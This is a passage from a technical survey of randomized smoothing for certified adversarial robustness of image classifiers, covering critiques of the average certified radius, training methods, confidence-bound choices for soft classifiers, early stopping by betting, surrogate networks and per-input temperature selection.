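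Sun and colleagues show that how the constant classifier ranks against the classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every input depends on the number of samples n. At σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher ACR at n = 50 (0.565 to 0.544), the lower at n = 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher again at n = 200 and every larger n. They also surveyed papers on smoothing at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these presented their own networks and claimed the best results to date, and seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

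Sun and colleagues mainly argue that the average certified radius (ACR) favours easy images and that this preference has shaped the training methods. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing to ACR, however close it is to the threshold. MACER builds this preference into its loss, since the robustness term ignores misclassified images. Sun and colleagues found the preference in every specialised method they tested, each of which produced more images with p_A near 1, and more with p_A near 0, than noise training did. They worry that a face recognition system could score well on ACR while never learning certain faces.

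To test the charge, they tried to reproduce the progress by making noise training concentrate on easy images. After a warm-up period, they discarded the training images with low vote shares. They sampled the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger, and updated these estimates every ten epochs from 16 noisy copies of each image. When the network classified an image correctly under a noise vector, they replaced that vector with a nearby one of the same length that made the network misclassify the image. The replacement has the same probability density under the Gaussian distribution because it has the same length.

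This recipe reached an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 on CIFAR-10, higher than all six methods in the paper's comparison. CAT-RS, the best of the six, reached 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. On ImageNet, the recipe achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain over noise training.

It does not follow that the gains were an illusion. Sun and colleagues recommend a fairer comparison, which fixes a radius and asks for the highest certified accuracy that a method achieves there at any σ. Applied to their own CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, it gives:

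| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
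| Easy-image recipe | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

Compared with noise training, MACER loses 2.6 points of accuracy on unperturbed images but gains 5.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 10.2 at 1.0 and 12.6 at 2.0. It is therefore the better of the two for someone who needs a guarantee at one of those radii, whatever the merits of ACR. Its certified accuracy is middling among the earlier methods, ahead of the others at radius 0.25 but behind them at 0.5 and 0.75.

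The easy-image recipe leads at every radius except zero, although Sun and colleagues built it to expose a flaw in the measure. Discarding hard training images is enough to show the effect. At σ = 0.5, it left accuracy on unperturbed images almost unchanged, at 68.4% against 68.7% for noise training, and raised certified accuracy at every radius above zero. Training on images that the network never learns seems to lower its accuracy on the rest. Sun and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress, but they object to a single number that hides where the progress happened. For comparisons across different n, they would replace it with the whole distribution of p_A over the test set.

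Evaluation practice has only partly changed. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported average certified radius (ACR) alongside certified accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, published three months later, Sun and colleagues compared methods by certified accuracy at each radius.

### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

The largest change since MACER is in the base classifier. Denoised smoothing places a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, and the certificate still holds because the theorem applies to the two networks together as one base classifier. The denoiser is now usually a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Smoothing needs only one of those steps. The classifier can then be a large pretrained model that was never trained on noisy images.

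Specialised training is still useful despite pretraining. The off-the-shelf combination that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 has a classifier of 87 million parameters. At its best σ for each radius, it reached a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5, 28.6% at 1.0 and 4.9% at 2.0. The networks in the table above are much smaller, yet CAT-RS and the easy-image recipe do better at all three radii, and the easy-image recipe certifies four times as many images at 2.0. The other specialised methods come within about a point of the combination at 0.5 and do better at 1.0 and 2.0. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image instead of 100,000, but this explains little of the gap, since 10,000 samples still allow radii up to 3.2 at σ = 1.0.

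Hedayatnia and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the denoiser. It estimates the noise imperfectly, so its output differs from a clean image, increasingly so as σ grows, and the classifier receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their remedy resembles SmoothAdv, except that the attack changes the noise instead of the image. For each training image, they draw a noise vector and shift it, usually in a single step, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising. They then fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result.

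On CIFAR-10, with the same 110-layer classifier that earlier methods use, this training gave a certified accuracy of 54.6% at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 46% and 38% in MACER's original results. At radius 0.25 it reached 69.6%, below MACER's 71% and SmoothAdv's 74.9%. The new figures come from 500 test images, so each is uncertain by about two percentage points.

On ImageNet they used a larger pretrained classifier and compared three versions of the approach. MACER's original results, for a smaller network without a denoiser, are in the last row:

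| Certified accuracy at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, pretrained classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned on shifted noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
| MACER (2020), best σ | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 18% | 14% |

The new figures come from only 100 test images, so each could be off by about five points. The shifted noise helps at all six radii, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap with MACER comes mostly from the denoiser and the pretrained classifier, which together have more than 600 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about which loss is better.

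None of the three rows with a denoiser uses a soft-radius loss, and neither does the easy-image recipe. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues used consistency regularisation (Jeong and Shin, 2020) to enlarge the radius of a network that chooses σ for each image, because it is the fastest of the competitive methods. For a network that has to perform well at large radii, they used a method from their own paper on ACR that they describe as the state of the art at those radii.

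Consistency regularisation works on the averaged softmax scores, as MACER does, but leaves out Φ⁻¹. It adds two terms to the classification loss. One measures how far the scores on each noisy copy are from the average, and is zero when every copy gets the same scores. The other is the entropy of the averaged scores, which is zero when a single class has an average of 1. Together they push z_A towards 1 and the other averages towards 0, which enlarges the soft radius. Neither term needs the true label, so unlike MACER's hinge they also act on images the network misclassifies. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, consistency regularisation had a higher ACR than MACER at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, and its ACR was within 0.003 of MACER's at σ = 1.0.

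The soft radius has largely disappeared from recent training objectives, but averaged softmax scores are still used. AdvMacer (2023) was a late example of a method that maximises the radius directly. MACER now serves mainly as a baseline.

Other recent work changes the noise instead of the loss. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, by Kung and Chen (2024), chooses σ separately for each input at test time, and obtained its largest radii by combining this with a specialised training method. *CEAR* (2026), which certifies ensembles of networks, varies the noise level during training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained this way lost certified accuracy more slowly as the radius grew.

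Lin and colleagues prefer to avoid training on noisy images. They argue that it requires extra computation, can lower accuracy on clean images, and means smoothing must be planned for before training instead of added to a finished network. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without noise training.

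## Certifying a soft smoothed classifier from finite samples

Training can use a rough estimate of the soft radius, because no one relies on it as a guarantee. But a certificate requires a lower bound on the averaged score z_A that is wrong with probability at most α. The exact method for vote counts does not apply to averaged scores, and the usual substitutes give smaller radii for the most confident predictions.

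### Why votes allow an exact limit

A vote is either 0 or 1, so the vote share p_A determines its distribution. The number of votes for class A among n noisy copies therefore follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p_A, which is all the Clopper–Pearson method requires.

A softmax score can take any value between 0 and 1, and many distributions of scores have the same mean. For example, z_A is 0.9 for a network that gives A a score of 0.9 on every noisy copy, and also for one that gives A a score of 1 on 90% of the copies and 0 on the rest. For the first network, the score on a single copy equals the mean, while for the second, an average over 100 copies is typically off by 0.03. A confidence bound on z_A must therefore either hold for every distribution between 0 and 1 or use the spread of the sampled scores.

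Zhai and colleagues give one limit of each kind. Let ẑ_A be the average score of class A over n noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores and gives the lower limit

ẑ_A − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses the sample variance S² and gives

ẑ_A − √(2S² ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The middle term shrinks as the scores become more alike. The last term accounts for estimating the variance from the same sample, and it remains even if every score is identical. The logarithm contains a 2 because α has to cover two errors, an average that is too high and a sample variance that is too low.

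At α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the Bernstein limit is higher than the Hoeffding limit whenever the variance is below about 0.21. Scores with mean z have a variance of at most z(1 − z), so this condition holds for every mean above 0.7. The variance must be below 0.11 with 1,000 samples and below 0.0003 with 100, so Hoeffding usually gives the higher limit for very small samples.

Delattre and colleagues explain when the variance is likely to be low. If a network's score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.4, for example, the variance is at most 0.01. This bound could replace the sample variance, but computing L exactly is intractable for common networks, and the upper bounds on L that are easy to compute are often far too high.

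### The certification procedure

Algorithm 2 of Zhai and colleagues follows the procedure for votes, with averages in place of counts:

1. Run the network on a small first batch of n₀ noisy copies and average the softmax outputs. The class with the highest average becomes the candidate.
2. Draw n new noisy copies and run the network on them. For each class, keep a running total of the scores and, for the Bernstein version, a second total of their squares.
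3. Divide the candidate's total by n to get ẑ_A. The Bernstein version also computes S² as (sum of squares − (sum of scores)²/n)/(n − 1).
4. Compute the Hoeffding or the Bernstein lower limit.
5. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the one-score radius, σΦ⁻¹ of the limit. Otherwise abstain.

Keeping two totals per class avoids storing 100,000 softmax vectors. But the subtraction in step 3 loses precision when the scores barely vary, so the totals need 64-bit arithmetic. If the computed variance were too small, the limit would be too high and the certificate invalid.

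The guarantee is the same as for votes, even if the class chosen from the first batch is wrong. But one has to choose between the two versions before seeing the second batch, because computing both limits and keeping the higher one would require splitting α between them.

### How much the limits cost

Suppose n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and the average score is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. The Hoeffding limit is 0.8941 and the Bernstein limit is 0.8986. For 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the Clopper–Pearson limit is about 0.8970. The corresponding radii are 1.25σ, 1.27σ and 1.26σ, close to the 1.28σ that infinitely many samples would give. The Bernstein limit is higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit because the scores' variance of 0.01 is lower than the votes' variance of 0.09.

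The differences grow as the average score approaches 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. For an average score of 0.999 with a variance of 0.0001, the true radius is 3.09σ. The Bernstein limit certifies 3.01σ and the Hoeffding limit only 2.46σ.

If every sampled score is 1, each method reaches the largest radius that it can ever certify. In units of σ, these ceilings are:

| Samples n | Clopper–Pearson (votes) | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
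|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.57 | 2.52 |

With unanimous votes, the Clopper–Pearson limit falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n, and the Bernstein limit by 7 ln(2/α)/(3n). At α = 0.001, the Bernstein method therefore needs about 2.6 times as many samples to reach the same maximum certified radius. Hoeffding's shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, so it would take more than 700 million samples to reach 3.81σ.

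These ceilings come from the inequalities, not from soft smoothing itself. The random labels used to prove the soft theorem also avoid them. If one draws a label for each noisy copy according to its softmax probabilities, the number of A labels is binomial with probability z_A. Clopper–Pearson then gives a valid lower limit on z_A, and the ceiling on the certified radius is 3.81σ.

The random labels add noise, however, so this method is not always better. For scores with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, it gives a limit of about 0.8970, below the Bernstein limit of 0.8986. It does better when A scores 0.9999 on every copy. A typical sample of 100,000 labels then contains 10 that are not A, which gives a certified radius of 3.49σ, compared with 3.45σ from the Bernstein limit and 2.51σ from the Hoeffding limit. The true radius is 3.72σ.

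### The measured gap between soft and hard certificates

Zhai and colleagues compared hard and soft certificates on nine CIFAR-10 networks. At each of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, they used one network trained on noisy images, one trained with SmoothAdv and one trained with MACER. They certified each network's hard classifier with Clopper–Pearson limits and its soft classifiers, at several values of β, with empirical Bernstein limits. The hard certificates were consistently larger.

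At a finite β, the averaged score is often below the vote share, which reduces the soft radius. The Bernstein limit reduces it further because it is looser than Clopper–Pearson. Zhai and colleagues found that a gap remained as β became very large, when the averaged score equals the vote share, and they attributed it to the looser limit.

The network from the earlier examples that gives A a score of 0.6 on every noisy copy at β = 1 separates the two effects. There are two classes, and A wins every vote. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radii in units of σ are:

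| Classifier | Infinitely many samples | Bernstein or Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Soft, β = 16 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 2.44 |
| Soft, β = 100 | 8.7 | 3.57 | 2.52 |
| Hard | unbounded | 3.81 | – |

At β = 16 the soft certificate is 0.88σ smaller than the hard one, almost entirely because its average is lower. At β = 100 the average is nearly 1, and the remaining difference of 0.24σ comes from the limit.

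The looser Bernstein limit matters very little for less confident predictions. Given votes with a share of 0.9, Clopper–Pearson and the Bernstein limit both certify about 1.26σ. At a share of 0.99, they certify 2.29σ and 2.28σ. On most images, therefore, a large gap between soft and hard certificates must come from the averages.

The one-score radius in Algorithm 2 puts the soft classifier at a third disadvantage, because softmax scores spread over the rival classes more than votes do. Comparing the two classifiers with this radius therefore favours the hard one.

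One of the earlier example networks has a soft radius more than five times its hard radius, so the experiment does not show that the hard certificate is always larger.

### Several limits at once

The two-score radius avoids the third handicap, but it needs an upper bound on the runner-up's score as well as a lower bound on the top class's score. The true runner-up is unknown, and an upper bound on the wrong class's score does not certify the radius.

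The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which allows the limit for each of the K classes to fail with probability at most α/K. The probability that any of the limits fails is then at most α, no matter how the scores depend on one another. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each limit may fail with probability at most one in a million.

This widens the limits less than one might expect, since they depend on α only through a logarithm. Dividing α = 0.001 by 1,000 doubles ln(1/α), so Hoeffding's margin grows by 41%, from 0.0059 to 0.0083 at n = 100,000. With averaged scores of 0.45 and 0.10, the certified two-score radius is then 0.54σ, compared with 0.58σ for infinitely many samples. The one-score formula certifies nothing for these scores. The largest certifiable radius also falls, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ for votes and from 3.57σ to 3.40σ for scores with Bernstein limits.

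Delattre and colleagues compared the two-score and one-score radii on images from the ImageNet test set, using a base classifier that combines a denoiser with a large pretrained network. They computed both radii from 10,000 samples with Bernstein limits. They report equal radii at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5 the two-score radius was 1.28 and the one-score radius was 0.59, and at σ = 0.6 they were 0.56 and 0. Heavier noise lowers both radii, but it also spreads the scores over more classes, so the one-score radius reaches zero first.

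The ratio of the two values reported at σ = 0.5, about 2.2, is more reliable than the values. The reported figure at σ = 0.25 is 5.89, but with a Bernstein bound, 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 0.73 at that noise level. The figures are probably the gaps Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B) before multiplication by σ/2, since unanimous scores would give a gap of about 5.8. If so, the radii at σ = 0.5 are 0.32 and 0.15.

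### Grouping the classes

The class partitioning method from *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* merges unlikely classes so that it needs fewer confidence bounds. It uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to identify the leader and the runner-up, then puts all other classes into one group. While the group has more votes than the runner-up, the method removes the group's class with the most votes and gives it its own bound. It then draws n new copies, computes a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for each remaining class or group, and splits α equally among these bounds.

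For example, suppose the first batch gives 45 votes to A, 20 to B, 15 to C, 10 to D and 10 to other classes. The group starts with 35 votes, more than B has, so C is removed from it. The group then has 20 votes, no more than B, so the merging stops. There are four limits, for A, B, C and the group, so each may fail with probability 0.00025 instead of 0.000001.

Merging is safe because a group's share is at least as large as that of any of its members, so an upper limit on the group is also an upper limit on each class in it. The experiments usually used three to five limits, even on ImageNet. At high noise levels, where votes are spread out, the method did about as well as the full Bonferroni correction, which beat the one-score radius. At low noise levels, it nearly matched the one-score radius, which then beat the Bonferroni correction. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on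 CIFAR-10.

The method is designed for votes and suits them better than scores, because a soft classifier gives every class some probability. One can still use it with scores by adding up a group's softmax probabilities on each noisy copy and applying the Bernstein limit to the total, which also lies between 0 and 1. But for the ten-class network that gives "cat" 0.46 and each other class 0.06, the group's total starts at 0.48, and the method removes classes until only one is left. It ends with ten limits, as many as without grouping.

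### Is it wrong to split α in two?

Only two classes appear in the radius formula, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* argues that giving each of them α/2 is an error, because the confidence limits depend on one another and the sample determines which classes are compared. The paper supports this with a counterexample based on a simulated vote distribution, and it attributes the error to earlier work, including Voráček's 2024 paper.

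For example, suppose the vote shares are 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.19 for C. A first batch of 100 copies ranks C above B about four times in ten. An upper limit then computed for C alone from 100,000 new copies is about 0.194, which is below B's true share. At α = 0.001, the resulting radius is too large in about 35% of runs, instead of the 0.1% that α allows.

However, α/2 is enough for each limit if the procedure picks the leader from a separate first batch and then uses the largest upper limit over all its rivals. This argument is not in the paper. Let B be the rival with the highest true score, which is a fixed class, though unknown. The largest upper limit is at least as high as B's, even if the limits for other rivals are too low. The certificate can therefore be wrong only if the leader's lower limit or B's upper limit fails. Each fails with probability at most α/2, so the total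 error probability is at most α.

The full correction is needed for a stronger claim, that all K limits hold at once. A procedure that picks the leader from the same sample it uses for the limits needs a correction of this kind, because any of the K classes might look like the leader by chance. The full correction is unnecessarily strict when a separate first batch picks the leader. At n = 100,000, dividing α by 2 instead of 1,000 raises the ceiling for the two-score radius with Bernstein limits from 3.40σ to 3.55σ. The class partitioning method also fixes its leader and groups in advance, so it could use α/2 for every limit.

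### A single limit on the gap

Another approach puts a single bound on the difference between the classes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* subtracts the largest score of any other class from the leading class's score on each noisy copy, then averages these differences. The expected difference is at most z_A − z_B, because the expected value of the largest rival score is at least the largest expected rival score. A lower confidence bound on the expected difference is therefore also a valid lower bound on z_A − z_B, with no need to split α.

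The paper uses the gap in a linear bound on the radius, which is weak for confident predictions. A better use is possible. Among all pairs of scores with the same gap, the two-score radius is smallest when the scores lie symmetrically around one half. A lower limit g on the gap therefore certifies a radius of at least

σΦ⁻¹((1 + g)/2).

With infinitely many samples, the radius computed from g is never smaller than the one-score radius, because on every noisy copy the largest rival's probability is at most one minus the leader's. For the "cat" network, g is 0.40, which gives a radius of 0.52σ. The two-score radius is 0.73σ, and the one-score formula certifies nothing.

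However, the paper's estimate of the two-score radius is not valid. The theorem requires Φ⁻¹ of the averaged scores, but the paper applies Φ⁻¹ to the scores on each noisy copy and then averages the results, which gives a different quantity because Φ⁻¹ is nonlinear. To keep the values finite, the paper replaces Φ⁻¹ with the first few terms of its Taylor series around one half. It shows that this replacement is conservative for each score, but that does not make the average conservative.

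Suppose there are two classes, and A scores 0.99 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.2 on the other 20%. The averaged score is 0.832, so the theorem gives a radius of 0.96σ. Averaging Φ⁻¹ of the individual scores gives 1.69σ. If the copies with a score of 0.99 fill a half-space, the soft classifier switches to the other class at a distance of 1.15σ, so a radius of 1.69σ is too large. Averaging only the first term of the Taylor series gives a valid 0.83σ, because averaging a linear function of the scores is the same as applying it to the averaged score. Using three terms gives 1.19σ, which again exceeds the true distance.

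The paper also states the empirical Bernstein inequality with ln(1/α) instead of ln(2/α), which guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 2α, not α. With 100 samples at σ = 0.5, the new estimate certifies 34.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a gap of 0.9 between the Φ⁻¹ values, compared with 25.9% for the standard method. The higher figure is not evidence of a better certificate, because the estimate can exceed the true radius.

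The results for votes also look wrong. In one comparison, the standard method certifies nothing at gaps of 3.0 and above, while the new one certifies 53.8% of images at every gap from 3.0 to 4.5. Unanimous votes are the strongest evidence a sample can provide, and Clopper–Pearson is exact for them, so at any usual α no valid method could certify so far beyond the standard method's limit.

### Stopping early with betting

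Many images need far fewer than 100,000 samples, but one can't know in advance which ones. Repeatedly checking a Clopper–Pearson limit and stopping when it looks good is not valid, because each check is another chance to be wrong. A confidence sequence gives a limit after each sample, and all the limits are correct together with probability at least 1 − α, so one can stop at any time.

Betting gives a simple way to construct one. To test whether z_A could be as low as some value m, a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will be higher than m. Each score X multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(X − m), where the bettor chooses the stake λ, between 0 and 1/m, before seeing X. If z_A equals m, these bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. One can therefore reject every m for which the capital reaches 1/α. The smallest m not rejected is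 a lower limit on z_A.

The argument only requires scores between 0 and 1, so it covers both softmax scores and votes. If every score is 1 and the bettor always stakes the maximum, the capital after n samples is 1/mⁿ, which reaches 1/α when m = α^(1/n). This is the Clopper–Pearson limit for unanimous votes, so betting does not have the lower ceiling of the Bernstein method. But a maximum stake loses all the capital on a single score of 0, so practical strategies bet less and choose each stake from the earlier scores.

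Voráček applied betting and confidence sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024. Lin and colleagues timed his method with networks trained on noisy images, at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 seconds for standard voting, and certified 22.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 21.8%. On ImageNet it took 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5 and certified 34.2% instead of 34.6%. The certificate for each image is wrong with probability at most α, the same guarantee as with a fixed number of samples.

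### Replacing the samples with a second network

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, certify a new image with a single run of a second network, the surrogate, instead of sampling. They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image, store the vote shares, and train the surrogate to predict these shares from the clean image. The surrogate has the same architecture as the base classifier and starts from the same parameters, and training changes only its final part.

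The surrogate's prediction may be too high, so Soft Randomized Smoothing measures the surrogate's errors on a separate set of images, subtracting a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on each image's true vote share from the prediction. Conformal calibration then picks a margin δ that covers all but a chosen fraction of these differences. For a new image with a top prediction of q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If q − δ is above one half, the surrogate and the hard smoothed classifier also agree on the class, with the same probability as the certificate. The same calibration could use averaged scores with a Bernstein limit instead of votes.

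The method certified almost as many images as standard voting. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0, it certified 70.26%, compared with 70.88% for voting. On Tiny ImageNet, it certified 27.43%, compared with 27.98%. Preparing the training data and the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method required less total computation than voting with 10,000 samples only after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

The guarantee is weaker because the main experiments allowed a failure probability of 0.25 for both methods, 250 times the usual value. Lowering this probability requires a larger δ, which shrinks every radius. At a total failure probability of 0.001, δ would be close to the largest error in the calibration set, so a few badly predicted images would reduce the radii of all the others.

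The failure probability also applies to each image separately with sampling, but with calibration it applies only on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. A method that is always right on three quarters of the images and always wrong on the rest would satisfy a failure probability of 0.25. Park and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold if the kind of images changes. This matters for security because an attacker's images are not random draws from the calibration source. Even a correct certificate for the clean image covers only the smoothed classifier's answer under a perturbation. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and its answer may change.

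### Replacing the samples with a formula

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing also needs no noisy copies. It runs the network once on the clean image and treats the network's last hidden layer as a linear function of the input near that image. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the input produces Gaussian noise in the logits, with a variance given by a formula. The method also adds a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

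Next, it replaces the distribution of softmax outputs with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. It draws 100,000 vectors from this distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network, and counts how often the leading class has the highest probability. Finally, it applies a Clopper–Pearson limit to the count and computes the usual one-score radius.

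The limit accounts for the error from drawing finitely many vectors, but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real outputs under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian-based one when the variance of the logits is small, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, and the radius does not subtract the bound. The proof also leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length about 28, far outside the small neighbourhood in which a linear approximation is reliable.

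Their own results suggest that this error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, standard voting certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4% and 75.2% at σ = 0.5. Both methods are meant to estimate the same vote shares, and 100,000 votes measure a share to within about half a percentage point. The network therefore misclassifies most noisy copies, and the Dirichlet distribution describes a much more stable network than the one tested. Laplace-bridged smoothing takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8, but its radii are estimates with no proven link to the smoothed classifier and should not count as certificates.

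## Choosing the temperature and the noise level for each input

The certificates so far assume that β and σ are fixed before the image is known. The best values differ from image to image, so several methods choose β or σ at test time. Their reported radii are larger, but each certificate then applies only to the classifier chosen for that image, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks.

### The trade-off between average and variance

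A sampled radius depends on the leading class's average score and on how much that score varies between noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues point out that a vote gives the widest possible margin on each copy, but when scores are close to 0.5, voting raises their variance to 0.25, the largest possible. With a flat softmax, the leading class's score varies little between copies, but its average is low.

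If a score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits its variance under the noise to σ²L². With two classes, a softmax score changes by at most β/4 per unit of logit gap. If the gap changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and σ = 0.5, the variance is at most β²/64, which is 0.016 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 4. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the bound gives no information once β reaches 4.

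The following two-class network shows both effects. At β = 1 it gives A a score of 0.89 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.49 on the other 10%. Radii are in units of σ, and the last column uses empirical Bernstein limits at α = 0.001:

| Map | Average score of A | Standard deviation | Radius, infinitely many samples | Radius, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.25 | 0.615 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
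| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.850 | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Softmax, β = 4 | 0.946 | 0.16 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Softmax, β = 32 | 0.922 | 0.23 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Votes | 0.900 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

The standard deviation keeps rising with β, but the average rises and then falls, because a very sharp softmax turns the near-ties on 10% of the copies into clear losses. Here β = 4 is the best of the five maps, and it beats votes even when the votes use the tighter Clopper–Pearson limit, which gives them a radius of 1.11σ. For the earlier network that scores 0.6 on every copy, a sharper softmax always gives a higher average.

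### The LVM-RS procedure

Delattre and colleagues search for the best map separately for each image. They call the method Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing, or LVM-RS. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a first batch of noisy copies and store the logits.
2. Apply softmax, sparsemax and hardmax (a plain vote) to the stored logits at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, which correspond to β between 100 and 0.02.
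3. For each combination, average the scores, correct them with the empirical Bernstein limit and compute the two-score radius.
4. Keep the combination with the largest corrected radius.
5. Run the network on a new batch, apply the chosen map, and compute the prediction and its radius from the new scores alone.

Temperature does not change a vote, so there are 101 distinct maps. Trying them all requires no extra runs of the network. The method took 7.11 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.10 for standard voting, and 7.03 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 6.46.

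Once the first batch has been used to choose the map, the scores in the new batch are independent draws from a single distribution between 0 and 1, so the limit on their mean fails with probability at most α, whichever map the search picked. If the same batch were used both to choose the map and to compute the limit, the search would favour maps whose averages happened to be too high. The failure probability could then reach 101α, and each limit would have to be computed with α/101 to compensate.

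A small first batch can still lead to a poor choice. The Bernstein limit subtracts about 0.39 standard deviations at 100 samples but only 0.012 at 100,000, so a search on 100 samples tends to favour flat maps, whose low variance hardly matters in the final batch. The certificate remains valid, but its radius is somewhat smaller.

The procedure as printed has two flaws. First, it computes each class's confidence bound using the full α, but it should split α among the classes because it picks the top class from the final batch. With ten classes and 100,000 samples, this correction would barely change the radii. Second, the pseudocode subtracts the sampling margin from every class's average, but the classes other than the top one need upper bounds. The formula in the paper's main text correctly adds the margin for those classes.

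### Results, and where the gain comes from

The base classifier was a diffusion denoiser followed by a large pretrained transformer. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples and the best σ for each radius, the certified accuracies were:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, Clopper–Pearson | 86.72% | 74.41% | 58.25% | 40.96% | 29.91% |
| LVM-RS | 88.49% | 76.21% | 60.22% | 43.76% | 32.35% |

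On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, the gains ranged from nothing at radius 1.5 to 2.3 points at radius 1.0. The reported ImageNet figure of 14.31% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0 cannot come from the stated method, because the Bernstein limit with 10,000 samples and α = 0.001 allows a radius of at most 2.92σ. Getting that figure would require a different limit, more samples, or an upper limit for the rivals that is too low. The CIFAR-10 figures don't have this problem, because they are at radii of 3σ or less and the Bernstein limit with 100,000 samples allows up to 3.57σ.

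LVM-RS differs from standard voting in its map, its confidence limit and its radius formula. The ablations compare radii, not certified accuracy, so they can't divide the gain between the three:

- **Limit.** Delattre and colleagues compared Bernstein with Hoeffding on 1,000 ImageNet images. They left out Clopper–Pearson, the limit that the baseline uses.
- **Map.** On one ImageNet image at σ = 1.0, softmax and sparsemax at a well-chosen temperature gave larger radii than votes. But the votes also got Bernstein limits, which suit them less well than Clopper–Pearson.
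- **Radius formula.** On ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, the two-score radius was more than twice the one-score radius.

The accuracy tables suggest that the radius formula matters most at high noise. According to the paper, its certified accuracies use the two-score radius, but its baseline looks like one-score certification. At σ = 0.5, the baseline certified 74.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0 and 50.4% at radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues got 73.5% and 49.5% for the same kind of model with the standard procedure, which uses the one-score radius and 10,000 samples.

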